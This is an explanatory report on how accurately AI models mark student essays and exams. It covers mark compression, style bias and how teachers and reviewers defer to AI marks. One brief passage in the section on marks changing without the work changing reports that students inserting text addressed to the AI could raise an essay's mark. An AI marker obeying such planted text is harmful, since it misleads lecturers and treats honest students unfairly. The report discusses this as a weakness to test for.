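At Cambridge, the AI agreed with the official marks about as well as human markers often agree with each other, but at Manchester Metropolitan it put almost two-thirds of essays in the wrong band. OpRaise concludes that band agreement was too low at all three universities for any use of AI marking.

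The average difference was the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but the QWK was much lower at Nottingham. This is partly because Nottingham's official marks were closer together, so randomly shuffling the marks would have produced smaller errors there. Comparing QWK between universities can therefore be misleading.

Even so, the results at Manchester Metropolitan were clearly worse on every measure. OpRaise suggests that the design of the assessments, the students or the marking culture could be responsible. Lecturers there may also agree less with each other, but the study cannot test this because each essay had only one official mark. Because the average volunteer supplied six essays, a few students with an unusual style could also have strongly influenced the results.

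Corsi and colleagues checked the results on the 608 essays that had not been used to choose the prompts, and the best QWK at each university hardly changed. They also found that no model was best at every university. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three at Cambridge and the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan. A university that chose its AI marker based on Cambridge's results could therefore pick the wrong one for its own essays.

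Averaging the three models' marks did not reliably beat the best single model, because the models made similar mistakes. QWK between each pair of models was above 0.74, far higher than their agreement with people at Nottingham or Manchester Metropolitan. At least two of the three chose the same band for over 99% of essays, and all three did so for 56%. When OpRaise had the models mark a sample again, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Consistent marks can still be wrong, so a department that sent essays to a lecturer only when the models disagreed would miss the errors they shared.

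The AI marks were also higher for longer essays and for those with a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more linking words. These correlations were mostly small, and vocabulary was the feature most strongly related to the combined mark. The same features had almost no relationship with the human marks, which suggests that the models' marks and the lecturers' marks partly measured different things. The correlations don't prove that a student could gain marks by swapping plain words for rarer ones.

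### Mark compression

OpRaise found that every AI gave essays with a human mark of 75 several marks fewer on average, and essays with a human mark of 50 several more. This is called mark compression. AI marks tend to bunch in the middle, so strong work is marked too low and weak work too high.

A simple invented rule shows what this does to students:

AI mark = 60 + 0.6 × (human mark − 60)

An essay worth 60 still gets 60. An essay worth 75 is 15 marks above 60. The rule shrinks that gap to 9, so the student gets 69 and misses a First. An essay worth 38 is 22 marks below 60. The rule shrinks that gap to about 13, so the student gets 47 and passes instead of failing. With marks rounded to whole numbers, a student would need work worth at least 76 to get a First and would fail only with work worth 25 or less.

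Two common measures would not detect this at all. The rule keeps the essays in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. If the class average is 60, the positive and negative differences cancel out, so the average signed difference is zero. A department that checked only whether the AI's average matched last year's would find nothing wrong.

OpRaise measured compression by comparing the spread of the AI's marks with that of the human marks. A score of 1 means no compression, and the scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. Prompts that warned the models about compression did not fix it, and averaging the models' marks could not help because all the models compressed their marks.

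Some of this gap comes from inconsistency in the lecturers' own marking. A lecturer who gives an essay 75 may have been in a generous mood, and a second lecturer would probably give it a little less. If lecturers' marks average 63 and correlate at 0.7, essays that one lecturer marks at 75 will get about 71 from another. A perfectly steady marker would also produce a narrower spread than real lecturers, because it would not add random errors. With a correlation of 0.7 between lecturers, its compression score would be √0.7, or 0.84. Claude's 0.82 at Nottingham might therefore be nearly harmless. Gemini's 0.47 is harder to explain this way. Even the lowest correlation that the older psychology study found on compulsory units would give a score of 0.69, although correlations on optional units were lower.

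The choice of prompts may have made compression worse. The team chose the prompts with the smallest errors, and a marker who is unsure how good an essay is makes smaller errors on average by giving marks near the middle of the scale.

A university could try to stretch the marks back out. Under the invented rule, dividing each AI mark's distance from 60 by 0.6 does this perfectly. But real AI marks also contain random errors, and stretching enlarges those too, so an error of three marks becomes one of five.

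### Newer models and other kinds of work

Several 2026 papers cover stronger models released since OpRaise's tests, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, although none covers the latest releases. These papers suggest that marking accuracy depends at least as much on the kind of work as on the model.

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers from mock GCSEs, each marked independently by two examiners. GCSEs are the exams that most pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken and two people had marked. Yeadon and colleagues tested five models on several kinds of physics work, most of it from Durham University.

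| Work | Measure | AI and human markers | Human markers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE maths (Fox and colleagues) | QWK | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GCSE science (Fox and colleagues) | QWK | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| GCSE English (Fox and colleagues) | QWK | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Computer vision exam (Habibullah and colleagues) | Average difference, out of 35 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Physics plots (Yeadon and colleagues) | Average difference, out of 70 | 4.2 | 2.4 to 5.2 |
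| Short physics essays (Yeadon and colleagues) | Rank correlation | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The AI figures are for the best model in each test, except for the physics essays, where the figure is for the average of five models' marks.

The GCSE English result is impressive, since GPT-5.5 had only the mark scheme and a one-line instruction. But if two examiners agree at 0.65, a more consistent marker could reach about 0.8 by the reasoning above, so the model's 0.75 does not show that it judges writing better than examiners do. The English test also used only eight questions, and all three authors work for Medly AI, the company that supplied the mock exams. The price explains the interest in AI marking, since marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120, depending on the model.

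In the computer vision exam, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error, though it was one of the models that did poorly on many of OpRaise's essays. The comparison in the table slightly favours the model because it uses the average of two human marks, which varies less than one person's mark. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also checked whether using the AI as a third marker would introduce more disagreement than there already was between the two people. Gemini 3 Flash still did better than a human marker, and GPT-5.5 did about as well as one. Claude Opus 5 did worse, although it is newer than Gemini 3 Flash.

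Yeadon and colleagues attribute the differences to how clearly each task defines a good answer. A calculation has a right result, and a plot needs sensible axes, units and labels. On school and textbook physics questions, the models' rank correlations with human marks were between 0.72 and 0.85 without a model answer and higher with one. AI systems wrote the answers in this part of the study, so results for real students could be worse.

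The models also relied too heavily on the model answer. Their average error was 13% of the available marks when they had no model answer, and 32% when the researchers supplied a deliberately false one. A mistake in a lecturer's answer key could therefore lower the marks of every student who got the question right.

Five experienced markers showed almost no agreement on how to rank the 55 short physics essays, so no AI could have agreed with them well. When the researchers showed the models sample essays with their marks, the models' average error fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, less than half the average difference between two human markers, but the rank correlation stayed close to zero. The models had learned roughly what marks to give but not which essays deserved them, so someone who looked only at the average error would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

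The accuracy of AI marking seems to depend less on whether the work is an essay than on whether trained people can agree about it. AI did well on GCSE English, where professional examiners marked the answers with a detailed scheme and Medly chose answers from the full range of ability. It did badly on the physics essays, which markers judged to be of fairly similar quality, with most marks in the 60s. The guidance for those essays mainly listed content to look for. The OpRaise essays fall somewhere between the two.

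Karjus and colleagues had older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, mark about 1,500 trial exam essays by Estonian pupils in years 9 and 12, with mixed results. On a scale of 0 to 27, the lowest average error of any model was 2.7 points in year 9 and 3.4 in year 12. GPT-4.1 gave the year 12 essays almost five points too many on average. The paper's figures show that the models' scores were within the range of the human scores for 46% to 68% of essays in year 9 and 36% to 55% in year 12, although its conclusion says they always were. The range was also generous, because its lower limit was the sum of the lower human scores on each criterion and its upper limit was the sum of the higher ones.

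### Changes in the mark without a change in the work

Telling an AI model to mark strictly may make its marking less accurate. Habibullah and colleagues added a short instruction to the prompt to award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for code that didn't run. Of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 14 became unusable, and three of those gave nearly every student zero. The leading commercial models were less affected, but GPT-5.5's average error still rose from 2.4 to 4.4 marks out of 35. On a second exam, in machine learning, the same instruction made seven of the 17 models more accurate, because they had been too generous before.

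Telling a model to mark more generously can also reduce its average error while weakening the correlation between its marks and human marks. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, told six models to give more credit for partly correct reasoning in a discrete mathematics exam. The average error fell for all six. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error in the total score fell from 12.7 to 8.0 marks, but the correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With only 28 students, the drop in correlation could be due to chance.

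Writing style can affect the mark an AI gives, even when the prompt says to ignore it. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions, then rewrote each with grammar mistakes, in informal English and in the phrasing of a non-native speaker. They told two open-weight models to judge only the content. Informal English lowered essay marks by an average of 1.9 points out of 10 with one model and 1.2 with the other. Non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.9. In maths and programming, the penalties were mostly close to zero.

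The experiment was small and used older models. No human marked the rewritten versions, so lecturers might have penalised them too. Slang can also make an argument less precise. Still, a penalty for non-native phrasing would fall on the same students in every module. Ofqual cites research by Paul Newton suggesting that the public tolerates random errors in exam marks more readily than bias, because random errors favour nobody.

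The order in which an AI marks students' work can affect the marks if earlier work stays in the same conversation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok 4.1 Fast mark 50 reports by graduate students, first separately and then one after another in a single conversation. The marks changed significantly. Consistency between the separate marking and the marking in alphabetical order was 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with at least 0.67 when Grok marked a larger set separately more than once. A lecturer who pastes a whole class's work into one chat may therefore give a student a different mark because of whose work came before. Starting a new conversation for each piece of work, as OpRaise did, avoids this.

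Students may also try to influence the AI directly. Karjus and colleagues found that inserting text addressed to the AI could raise an essay's mark when the system had no protection against it. A university needs to test for this weakness before it relies on the marks.

Suppliers also update their models. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4's agreement with human markers fell between two dates. A test result applies to the model version and prompt used in the test.

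### Which marking systems experts can interpret

Knowing how a system reaches its marks would make it easier to find such problems before they affect students. Experts can fully interpret only one of the four kinds of system that Ofqual compares.

| | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained on marked answers | LLM with extra training on marked answers | LLM that follows a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
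| Can experts fully interpret how it produces a mark? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Can its builders list all its training data? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Could it learn bias from human marks? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could it learn bias from other data? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A feature-based engine measures things its designers have chosen, such as vocabulary or spelling errors, and combines them using weights learned from human marks. In a made-up example, the engine starts at 50, adds one mark for every 200 words and takes off half a mark for each spelling error. Anyone can see that this formula favours long essays, so a university can decide whether to accept that fault. A readable formula doesn't make the engine a good marker, and designers may even include length on purpose because it improves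 agreement with human marks.

A neural network learns its own features during training, as patterns of numbers that people usually can't interpret. Researchers have methods for estimating which words influenced a mark, but Ofqual warns that the explanations they produce can be misleading. LLMs are very large neural networks, so they have the same problem. A lecturer who asks a chatbot to mark an essay is using the kind of system in the last column, as OpRaise did, and can find its faults only by testing it.

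Systems that experts can interpret can mark some criteria as well as LLMs. Karjus and colleagues also built feature-based models for the language criteria in the Estonian essays, such as punctuation and vocabulary. These models did as well as the LLMs or better, though they had a small advantage because they could award fractions of a point. The researchers did not build them for the content and argument criteria, where it is much harder to say what to count.

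Extra training can make an LLM more accurate without making it easier to interpret. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open-weight models on about 3,900 examples from their two exams. On computer vision scripts that the models had not seen, the average error fell to between 1.8 and 2.0 marks out of 35, compared with a difference of 2.8 between the two human markers. The strict instruction then had almost no effect. Both approaches need hundreds or thousands of human-marked pieces of work, which a lecturer who sets a new essay question every year doesn't have.

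## Do teachers catch the errors in AI marks they review?

A university that lets an AI mark first relies on a reviewer to notice when the mark is wrong. In one experiment, researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers deliberately wrong marks. The teachers corrected about half of the error on average, although the correct mark was easy to work out. When the mark was too harsh, they corrected less of the error if they believed the mark came from an AI.

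### A wrong mark beside the right answers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, surveyed school teachers across Greece online. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own field, such as maths or Ancient Greek, with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, but the researchers had chosen it and it was always wrong. The correct mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

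| Suggested mark | Remaining error, colleague's label | Remaining error, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

In the harsh version, the raw averages differ by 0.20 points, so the remaining error was 14% larger under the AI label. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from the 0.30-point difference after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, experience, usual leniency and other characteristics. Either way, the label had a modest effect. On a 100-mark scale, 0.30 points would be three marks, enough to move a student with a 71 below a First.

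In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference. It may still have had an effect, because the confidence interval includes an increase of 0.30. When the researchers analysed both versions together, they did find a significant difference between them.

The harsh and lenient marks resemble the effects of mark compression. If a department's AI compresses marks, its best students depend on reviewers to raise marks that are too low, and the AI label made the Greek teachers less willing to do that. OpRaise also found much milder compression, of several marks out of 100 rather than 30, which a reviewer would find harder to notice.

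When the mark was harsh, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44), those in the humanities (0.53) and those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49). Among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and maths teachers, and those with lower self-ratings, the effect was small and could have been zero. This is weak evidence that people who are good with technology make worse reviewers. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, and the median self-rating was 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so many teachers in the lower half probably thought themselves skilled too.

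The experiment was artificial in ways that could make reviewers look better or worse than they are. Real reviewers don't get a list of right and wrong answers, and they often have a deadline and a pile of other scripts. But no student was going to receive these marks, and the median teacher finished the 21-question survey in about seven minutes, so teachers might take more care over a real result. Someone who reviews hundreds of marks from one system can also learn where it goes wrong, which isn't possible in a single exercise. The sample was somewhat older and better qualified than Greek teachers in general.

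Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered the experiment before it began, planning to compare 300 teachers who saw a colleague's mark with 300 who saw an AI's. They didn't mention separate harsh and lenient versions in the public registration, so another experiment needs to confirm the contrast between them.

### The pull of the number and the pull of the label

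Anchoring can pull a reviewer towards a 5 whoever gave it, and the AI label may make that pull stronger or weaker. A simple model treats the final mark as a weighted average:

final mark = (1 − w) × own judgement + w × suggested mark

The weight w runs from 0, for a reviewer who ignores the suggestion, to 1, for a reviewer who accepts it. Suppose a teacher would have given a piece of work 8 and sees a suggested mark of 5. If w is 0.5, the final mark is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5, or 6.5. If w is 0.2, it is 7.4. Each extra 0.1 of weight lowers the final mark by 0.3.

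We can use the model to estimate how much weight teachers gave the suggested mark in the harsh version of the experiment. If every teacher would have given the work 8 unaided, the remaining error of 1.38 out of a possible 3 implies a weight of 0.46 for a colleague's mark. Adding the adjusted difference of 0.30 to that error implies a weight of 0.56 for the AI's mark. By this estimate, less than a fifth of the error with the AI's mark came from the AI label, and the rest came from the suggested mark itself.

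The weight of 0.46 is probably too high, because some teachers would not have given the work 8 even without a suggestion. They may have thought the wrong answer deserved a larger deduction, or made a mistake. When the same teachers marked a different exercise earlier in the survey with no suggested mark, their marks had a standard deviation of more than two points, although the exercise varied by subject. The main experiment had no group that marked without a suggestion, so it can measure the extra effect of the AI label but not the effect of the suggested mark.

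The same average error can also result from very different behaviour. If the AI gives a 5 to work that deserves an 8, the average error is 1.5 whether every teacher gives it 6.5 or half give it 8 and half approve the 5. Teachers who all give 6.5 may have read the work and been pulled towards the AI's mark, but if half approve the 5, that half may not be checking at all.

Two more trials could help separate the effects. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and compare marking with no suggestion, with an AI's suggestion, and with a suggestion plus a short reason. Some suggestions would be right and others wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned for 3,000 teachers to mark real handwritten work. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot,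 and a third an assistant trained to be either fair or harsh. The researchers would also vary the student's name to see whether AI reduces or increases bias. The trials were due to end in January and July 2026, but no results appear to have been published yet.

Removing the label is another way to study its effect. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers compared three unlabelled marks for each of ten pieces of design work: a teaching assistant's, an AI's and a hybrid. The teaching assistant's mark was the most popular for six pieces and the AI's for four. So teachers sometimes prefer the AI's mark when they don't know where it came from, although reviewers rarely have three marks to choose from.

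Hiding the source of a mark from reviewers might remove their extra deference to AI, but they could still anchor on the number. It would also withhold useful information, because a reviewer who knows that a mark came from an AI, and that AIs tend to compress marks toward the middle, has a reason to look again at a good essay with a middling mark.

### Why a harsh mark might seem more credible

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers may see harshness as a sign of competence. A strict mark can make it seem that the AI noticed a fault the teacher missed, while a generous one looks as if the AI overlooked something.

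To test this, the researchers had teachers rate whoever had supposedly given the 5 on ability, understanding, fairness, intentions and responsibility. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect on the error teachers left uncorrected came through their opinion of the grader. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for about 0.22 points of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 0.14. These add up to more than the total effect of 0.30 because the ratings overlap. The other three ratings explained little.

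This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign the teachers' opinions of the grader. The teachers also rated the grader after choosing a mark, so someone who had barely changed the 5 might have rated it highly to justify that choice. Or a teacher who admires strict marking might both think well of a strict grader and mark strictly, without one causing the other.

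The paper is also inconsistent about whether teachers thought the AI more able than a colleague. Its explanation of the mediation result links the AI label to higher perceived ability in the harsh version. Elsewhere, it reports that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions, with a smaller difference in the harsh one. If the second account is right, teachers never thought the AI was more able than a colleague, but harshness lowered their opinion of the AI less than their opinion of a colleague.

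The teachers were generally lukewarm about AI marking. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average ratings were 0.03 for whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 for whether they were willing to let it grade, and −1.33 for whether this was ethically acceptable. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant".

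The two attitudes can be compatible. About three-quarters of the written comments that expressed reservations concerned moral matters, such as whether an AI would take account of a student's illness or family circumstances. A teacher can expect an AI to miss such matters and still trust it to count correct answers reliably. The comparison is also between groups of teachers, so it doesn't show that those who distrusted AI most were the ones who deferred to it. Even so, it shows that a university cannot rely on its staff's scepticism as a safeguard.

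### What teachers say about the final decision

Teachers who use AI marking in their own classrooms describe themselves as in charge. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) followed 21 teachers in Washington State who tried the AI platform Colleague AI for seven weeks with more than 600 students. Nineteen of them used it for marking, and *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed that part of the trial. An engineering teacher compared the AI to a new teaching assistant and added, "I still review and make final grading decisions."

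The teachers caught errors. A marine biology teacher noticed that the AI had marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on an assessment worth 10. Others found that it deducted points for things that were not in the rubric. Many ignored or adjusted the scores but valued the written comments as a first draft, though the comments also varied in quality. Of the 13 teachers who returned a survey about the marking, 57% found the AI's feedback useful to themselves or their students and 18% called it incorrect or misleading, with the figures weighted so that each teacher counted equally.

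Students caught problems too. In an English class, some asked their teacher whether a low score was accurate, because the comments were so positive.

But teachers can only report the errors they noticed. They can easily miss a 62 given to an essay worth 68, because it looks as reasonable as the correct mark, though a mark out of the wrong total is obvious. The platform's logs show that the AI scored 92% of submitted work in the typical classroom. The researchers did not use the logs to measure how often teachers changed a score, and they did not watch anyone mark. The teachers were volunteers, and some of the researchers work for the company behind the platform.

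In the interviews, the American teachers described the role they intended to play, whereas the Greek experiment measured how well teachers performed a similar role when a mark was wrong. Because AI scored most of the work, the American teachers had also become supported reviewers for much of their marking, even though they kept the power to decide. A teacher can sincerely report making every final decision even if suggested marks influenced many of them.

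### How explanations affect what reviewers catch

An AI can give reasons for its mark, which should make errors easier to find. *Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) tested this with 14 maths teachers at Geniebook, an education company in Singapore. The teachers had 30 minutes to mark 32 short answers by primary school pupils. They could mark each answer themselves, or look at the AI's mark and keep or change it.

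With half of the questions, the AI gave a step-by-step explanation listing the guideline and rubric it had used and its reason for awarding or withholding each mark. With the other half, it gave a short summary. It also labelled its confidence as high or low. When teachers chose to look at the AI's mark, they responded as follows:

| Explanation | AI's confidence | Wrong marks changed | Right marks kept |
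|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | High | 57% | 95% |
| Step by step | Low | 62% | 86% |
| Summary | High | 64% | 87% |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 64% |

Teachers who saw step-by-step explanations accepted more of the AI's marks, both right and wrong, than teachers who saw a summary. In interviews, some reasoned that if the AI was using the correct rubric, its mark was probably correct too. Reviewers given a detailed explanation may check it instead of the student's answer. Teachers given a summary were less sure how the AI had reached its mark, so they went back to the student's working. They found slightly more errors but also changed marks that had been right.

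Whether a review improves the marks depends on how many are wrong to begin with. Suppose an AI gets 10 marks in every 100 wrong, and a change always corrects a wrong mark and spoils a right one. Reviewers who behaved like those in the table's first row would correct about six wrong marks and spoil four or five right ones, leaving about nine wrong instead of 10. Reviewers like those in the last row would correct about seven but spoil 32, leaving 35 wrong.

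In general, review helps under these assumptions only if the AI's error rate is above

(1 − K) / (C + 1 − K)

where C is the share of wrong marks that reviewers change and K is the share of right marks that they keep. This gives a threshold of about 8% for the first row and 34% for the last. The real thresholds could be lower, because teachers who know that an AI is usually right would probably change fewer of its marks. But the calculation shows why a university cannot judge its reviewers only by how many errors they catch.

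The percentages are rough because the 14 teachers dealt with 448 answers between them, spread over four conditions, so some of the figures rest on a few dozen decisions at most. The difference between catching 57% and 69% of errors could easily be due to chance. Geniebook also funded the research and employed all of the teachers and two of the three authors.

One teacher said step-by-step explanations would also help if a parent appealed, because teachers could point to where each mark came from. An explanation can help a teacher defend a mark while making the teacher less likely to notice that it is wrong.

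### When reviewers defer too much and too little

The right amount of deference depends on how accurate the reviewer and the AI are. If their errors are unrelated and neither marks too high or too low on average, the best weight to give the AI in the anchoring model is

w = (reviewer's typical error)² / [(reviewer's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If a lecturer's marks are typically off by 6 points, the best weight to give an AI's marks is 0.8 when the AI is typically off by 3 points and 0.2 when it is typically off by 12. A lecturer who always weights the two marks equally relies too little on the more accurate AI and too much on the less accurate one. The Greek teachers had the answers in front of them, so the best weight for the AI's marks was close to zero and almost any deference to them was too much.

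Experts can also give an AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists examine chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. They compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the patient's medical history, which the AI did not have, did.

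Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the evidence. Their model uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = 0.87 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength is the number by which the AI's evidence should multiply the odds. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give both terms a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 9. The odds should rise to 2.25, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, and without the model's constant term, the radiologist reaches only about 35%. The paper calls this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

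The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The radiologists also did better with the AI when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. So they made too little use of strong evidence and let weak evidence mislead them.

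Part of the reason is that they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. A lecturer could make the same mistake with an essay. If polished vocabulary raises both the lecturer's mark and the AI's, the AI's mark looks like a second opinion but adds little information.

Reviewers can defer too much when an AI seems rigorous, since a harsh mark or a detailed explanation may make it look reliable even when it is wrong. They defer too little when they are already sure of their own view, or when a low-confidence warning makes them doubt correct marks. Neither error is a fixed trait of teachers or doctors, and telling reviewers to trust AI less would reduce the first error but increase the second.

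The problem in radiology persisted despite training and bonuses. The radiologists saw 50 example cases with the AI's output before they began, and about 60% had already used AI at work. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But the AI dates from 2019 and gave probabilities without reasons, so radiologists might make better use of a newer system that gives reasons.

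Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Few should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction, which is the arrangement most like a lecturer reviewing an AI's mark. A department that followed this advice would have lecturers mark some essays without seeing an AI's mark and leave the rest to the AI. No lecturer could then defend the AI's marks from their own reading of the essays.

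## Which ways of dividing the marking keep the judgement with the teacher?

A lecturer who only skims an essay will miss most of an AI's marking mistakes, but reading closely enough to catch them is already most of the work of marking. British colleges and universities ran into this problem in a pilot that Jisc organised from September 2025 to August 2026. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* questions the purpose of using AI if a person has to put significant effort into reviewing both the student's work and the AI's feedback.

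### What happened in Jisc's pilot

Staff in one strand of Jisc's AI marking and feedback pilot used three tools built for education: Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. Educators and students from 38 colleges and universities used these tools, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. In the other strand, staff built custom assistants in general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Jisc set few rules, but it required a person to keep oversight wherever AI marked work or gave feedback. It collected evidence through community sessions, feedback forms and one-to-one conversations, according to its *Insights from the AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2026).

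Jisc describes two ways in which oversight went wrong. The AI's feedback looked like a complete evaluation, so it could influence educators who meant to review it critically. Educators could also skim the work and the feedback and click "next". Jisc first took this for a lack of diligence, but then saw a logic in it, because people who adopt a tool to save time expect to be able to trust it to some extent.

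The time savings are uncertain. Tom Moule, who works on AI at Jisc, suggested in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) that academics might put in the same effort but give richer and faster feedback. Exam boards are also unsure about the savings. More than 60% of the awarding organisations surveyed for FE News' *Digital Assessment* call AI-assisted marking a priority, but the article still lists as an open question whether AI saves time once human review is included.

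Jisc's *Formative First* (2026) recommends starting with formative work, where feedback matters more than the mark. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports that participants got more accurate and consistent output when they wrote down their marking criteria clearly from the outset. Student Voice AI, a company that analyses student surveys, says in *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026) that Jisc's final report, published on 3 November 2026, found AI most useful for limited tasks such as expanding an educator's notes and structuring feedback, with the educator keeping the judgement.

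These findings come mostly from what participants told Jisc. TeacherMatic's *AI in Assessment and Feedback* acknowledges that the pilot "was not a controlled experiment", and Jisc's post on oversight gives no figures for how often educators changed the AI's feedback. The pilot is good evidence of where staff had trouble, but a department can't use it to estimate how many errors each way of working would catch.

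### Judging before or after the AI

In the simplest arrangement, the AI marks every script and the lecturer then opens each one with the mark and comments already on the screen. The lecturer will probably catch obvious slips but may leave much of a less obvious error in place, as the Greek teachers did. Checking a script can take anything from a few seconds to the time of a full reading, and the arrangement doesn't require the lecturer to read it in full.

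Jisc's preferred solution, which it calls dual marking, reverses the order:

1. The educator reads the work and makes notes on how well it succeeds overall and what stands out.
2. The AI produces its draft feedback, and the educator sees it for the first time.
3. The educator gives the AI both the notes on the work and any corrections to the draft.
4. The AI checks the work against each criterion and writes a second, fuller draft.

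A lecturer who has taken notes can see at once when the AI praises an argument they found confused. But the notes may not point to a specific mark. "Good sources, argument arrives late" could describe a 58 or a 66, so seeing an AI's 58 could still lower the lecturer's mark. Writing down a mark before seeing the AI's would prevent some of this and leave a record of what the lecturer thought. The lecturer still reads everything, so the AI saves only the time spent writing comments.

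Under a stricter proposal in Times Higher Education, educators would finish their marking and feedback as usual, and students who opted in would then receive extra AI feedback that the assessor had checked. The AI could not influence the marks, but staff would spend more time than they do now.

In a small Australian study, *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026) asked six assessors to form an initial judgement of much longer work before they looked at the output of a tool built on GPT-4. The work was a portfolio of lesson plans, pupils' work and reflections, which trainee teachers there must submit in their final year. The tool quoted passages from the portfolio under each professional standard, drafted feedback and suggested scores. The assessors had to check its suggestions against the portfolio and kept responsibility for the final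 score.

Each assessor marked one portfolio without the tool and then a different one with it. The average time fell from 79 minutes to about 13. The feedback covered an average of 6.8 of the seven standards, up from 5.3, and cited evidence more often. The AI's feedback broadly matched the assessors' in 52% of the judgements. In another 26%, the AI and the assessors reached similar conclusions from different evidence. They reached different conclusions in 15%, mostly where the judgement depended on context or implicit evidence. In the other 7%, the AI cited evidence the assessors had not mentioned. The assessors found the disagreements useful in moderation discussions, where markers align their standards, because they had to go back to the evidence and explain their reasons.

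Thirteen minutes seems too short to form an independent judgement, when assessors at this university typically spend three to four hours on a portfolio. The fastest took about eight minutes. Some of the drop in time could come from practice or from an easier portfolio, since everyone did the unaided task first, and the times with AI are approximate. The researchers measured time, workload and the form of the feedback, but not whether the scores were right. They say that the design cannot show that the AI caused the changes, and they warn that AI can make a judgement feel settled before anyone has tested it.

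### Suggestions from the teacher's own comments

Graide starts from the teacher's judgement in another way. According to Jisc, the teacher comments on some students' work, and the software, which does not use a large language model, looks for patterns that link features of the work to those comments. When a similar feature turns up in another student's work, Graide suggests the teacher's earlier comment, and the teacher confirms that it fits. Jisc compares this to a master checking an apprentice's work.

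Software that learns from a teacher's marking and reuses the feedback suits a class of 200 in which 40 students make the same algebra mistake. The teacher explains the mistake carefully a few times, and the software gives later students the same explanation instead of a shorter one written late at night. The teacher must mark enough work by hand for the software to learn from, so a small class with varied essays would gain little.

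The suggestions can also repeat the teacher's errors. If the teacher wrongly penalised an unusual but valid method early on, Graide may suggest the same criticism for everyone who used it, and the teacher may readily accept it because it sounds like their own opinion. If a student has a completely new idea, no earlier comment will fit it. The teacher needs to check the suggestions and also read the work for anything they leave out.

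### Comparing a lecturer's mark with an AI's

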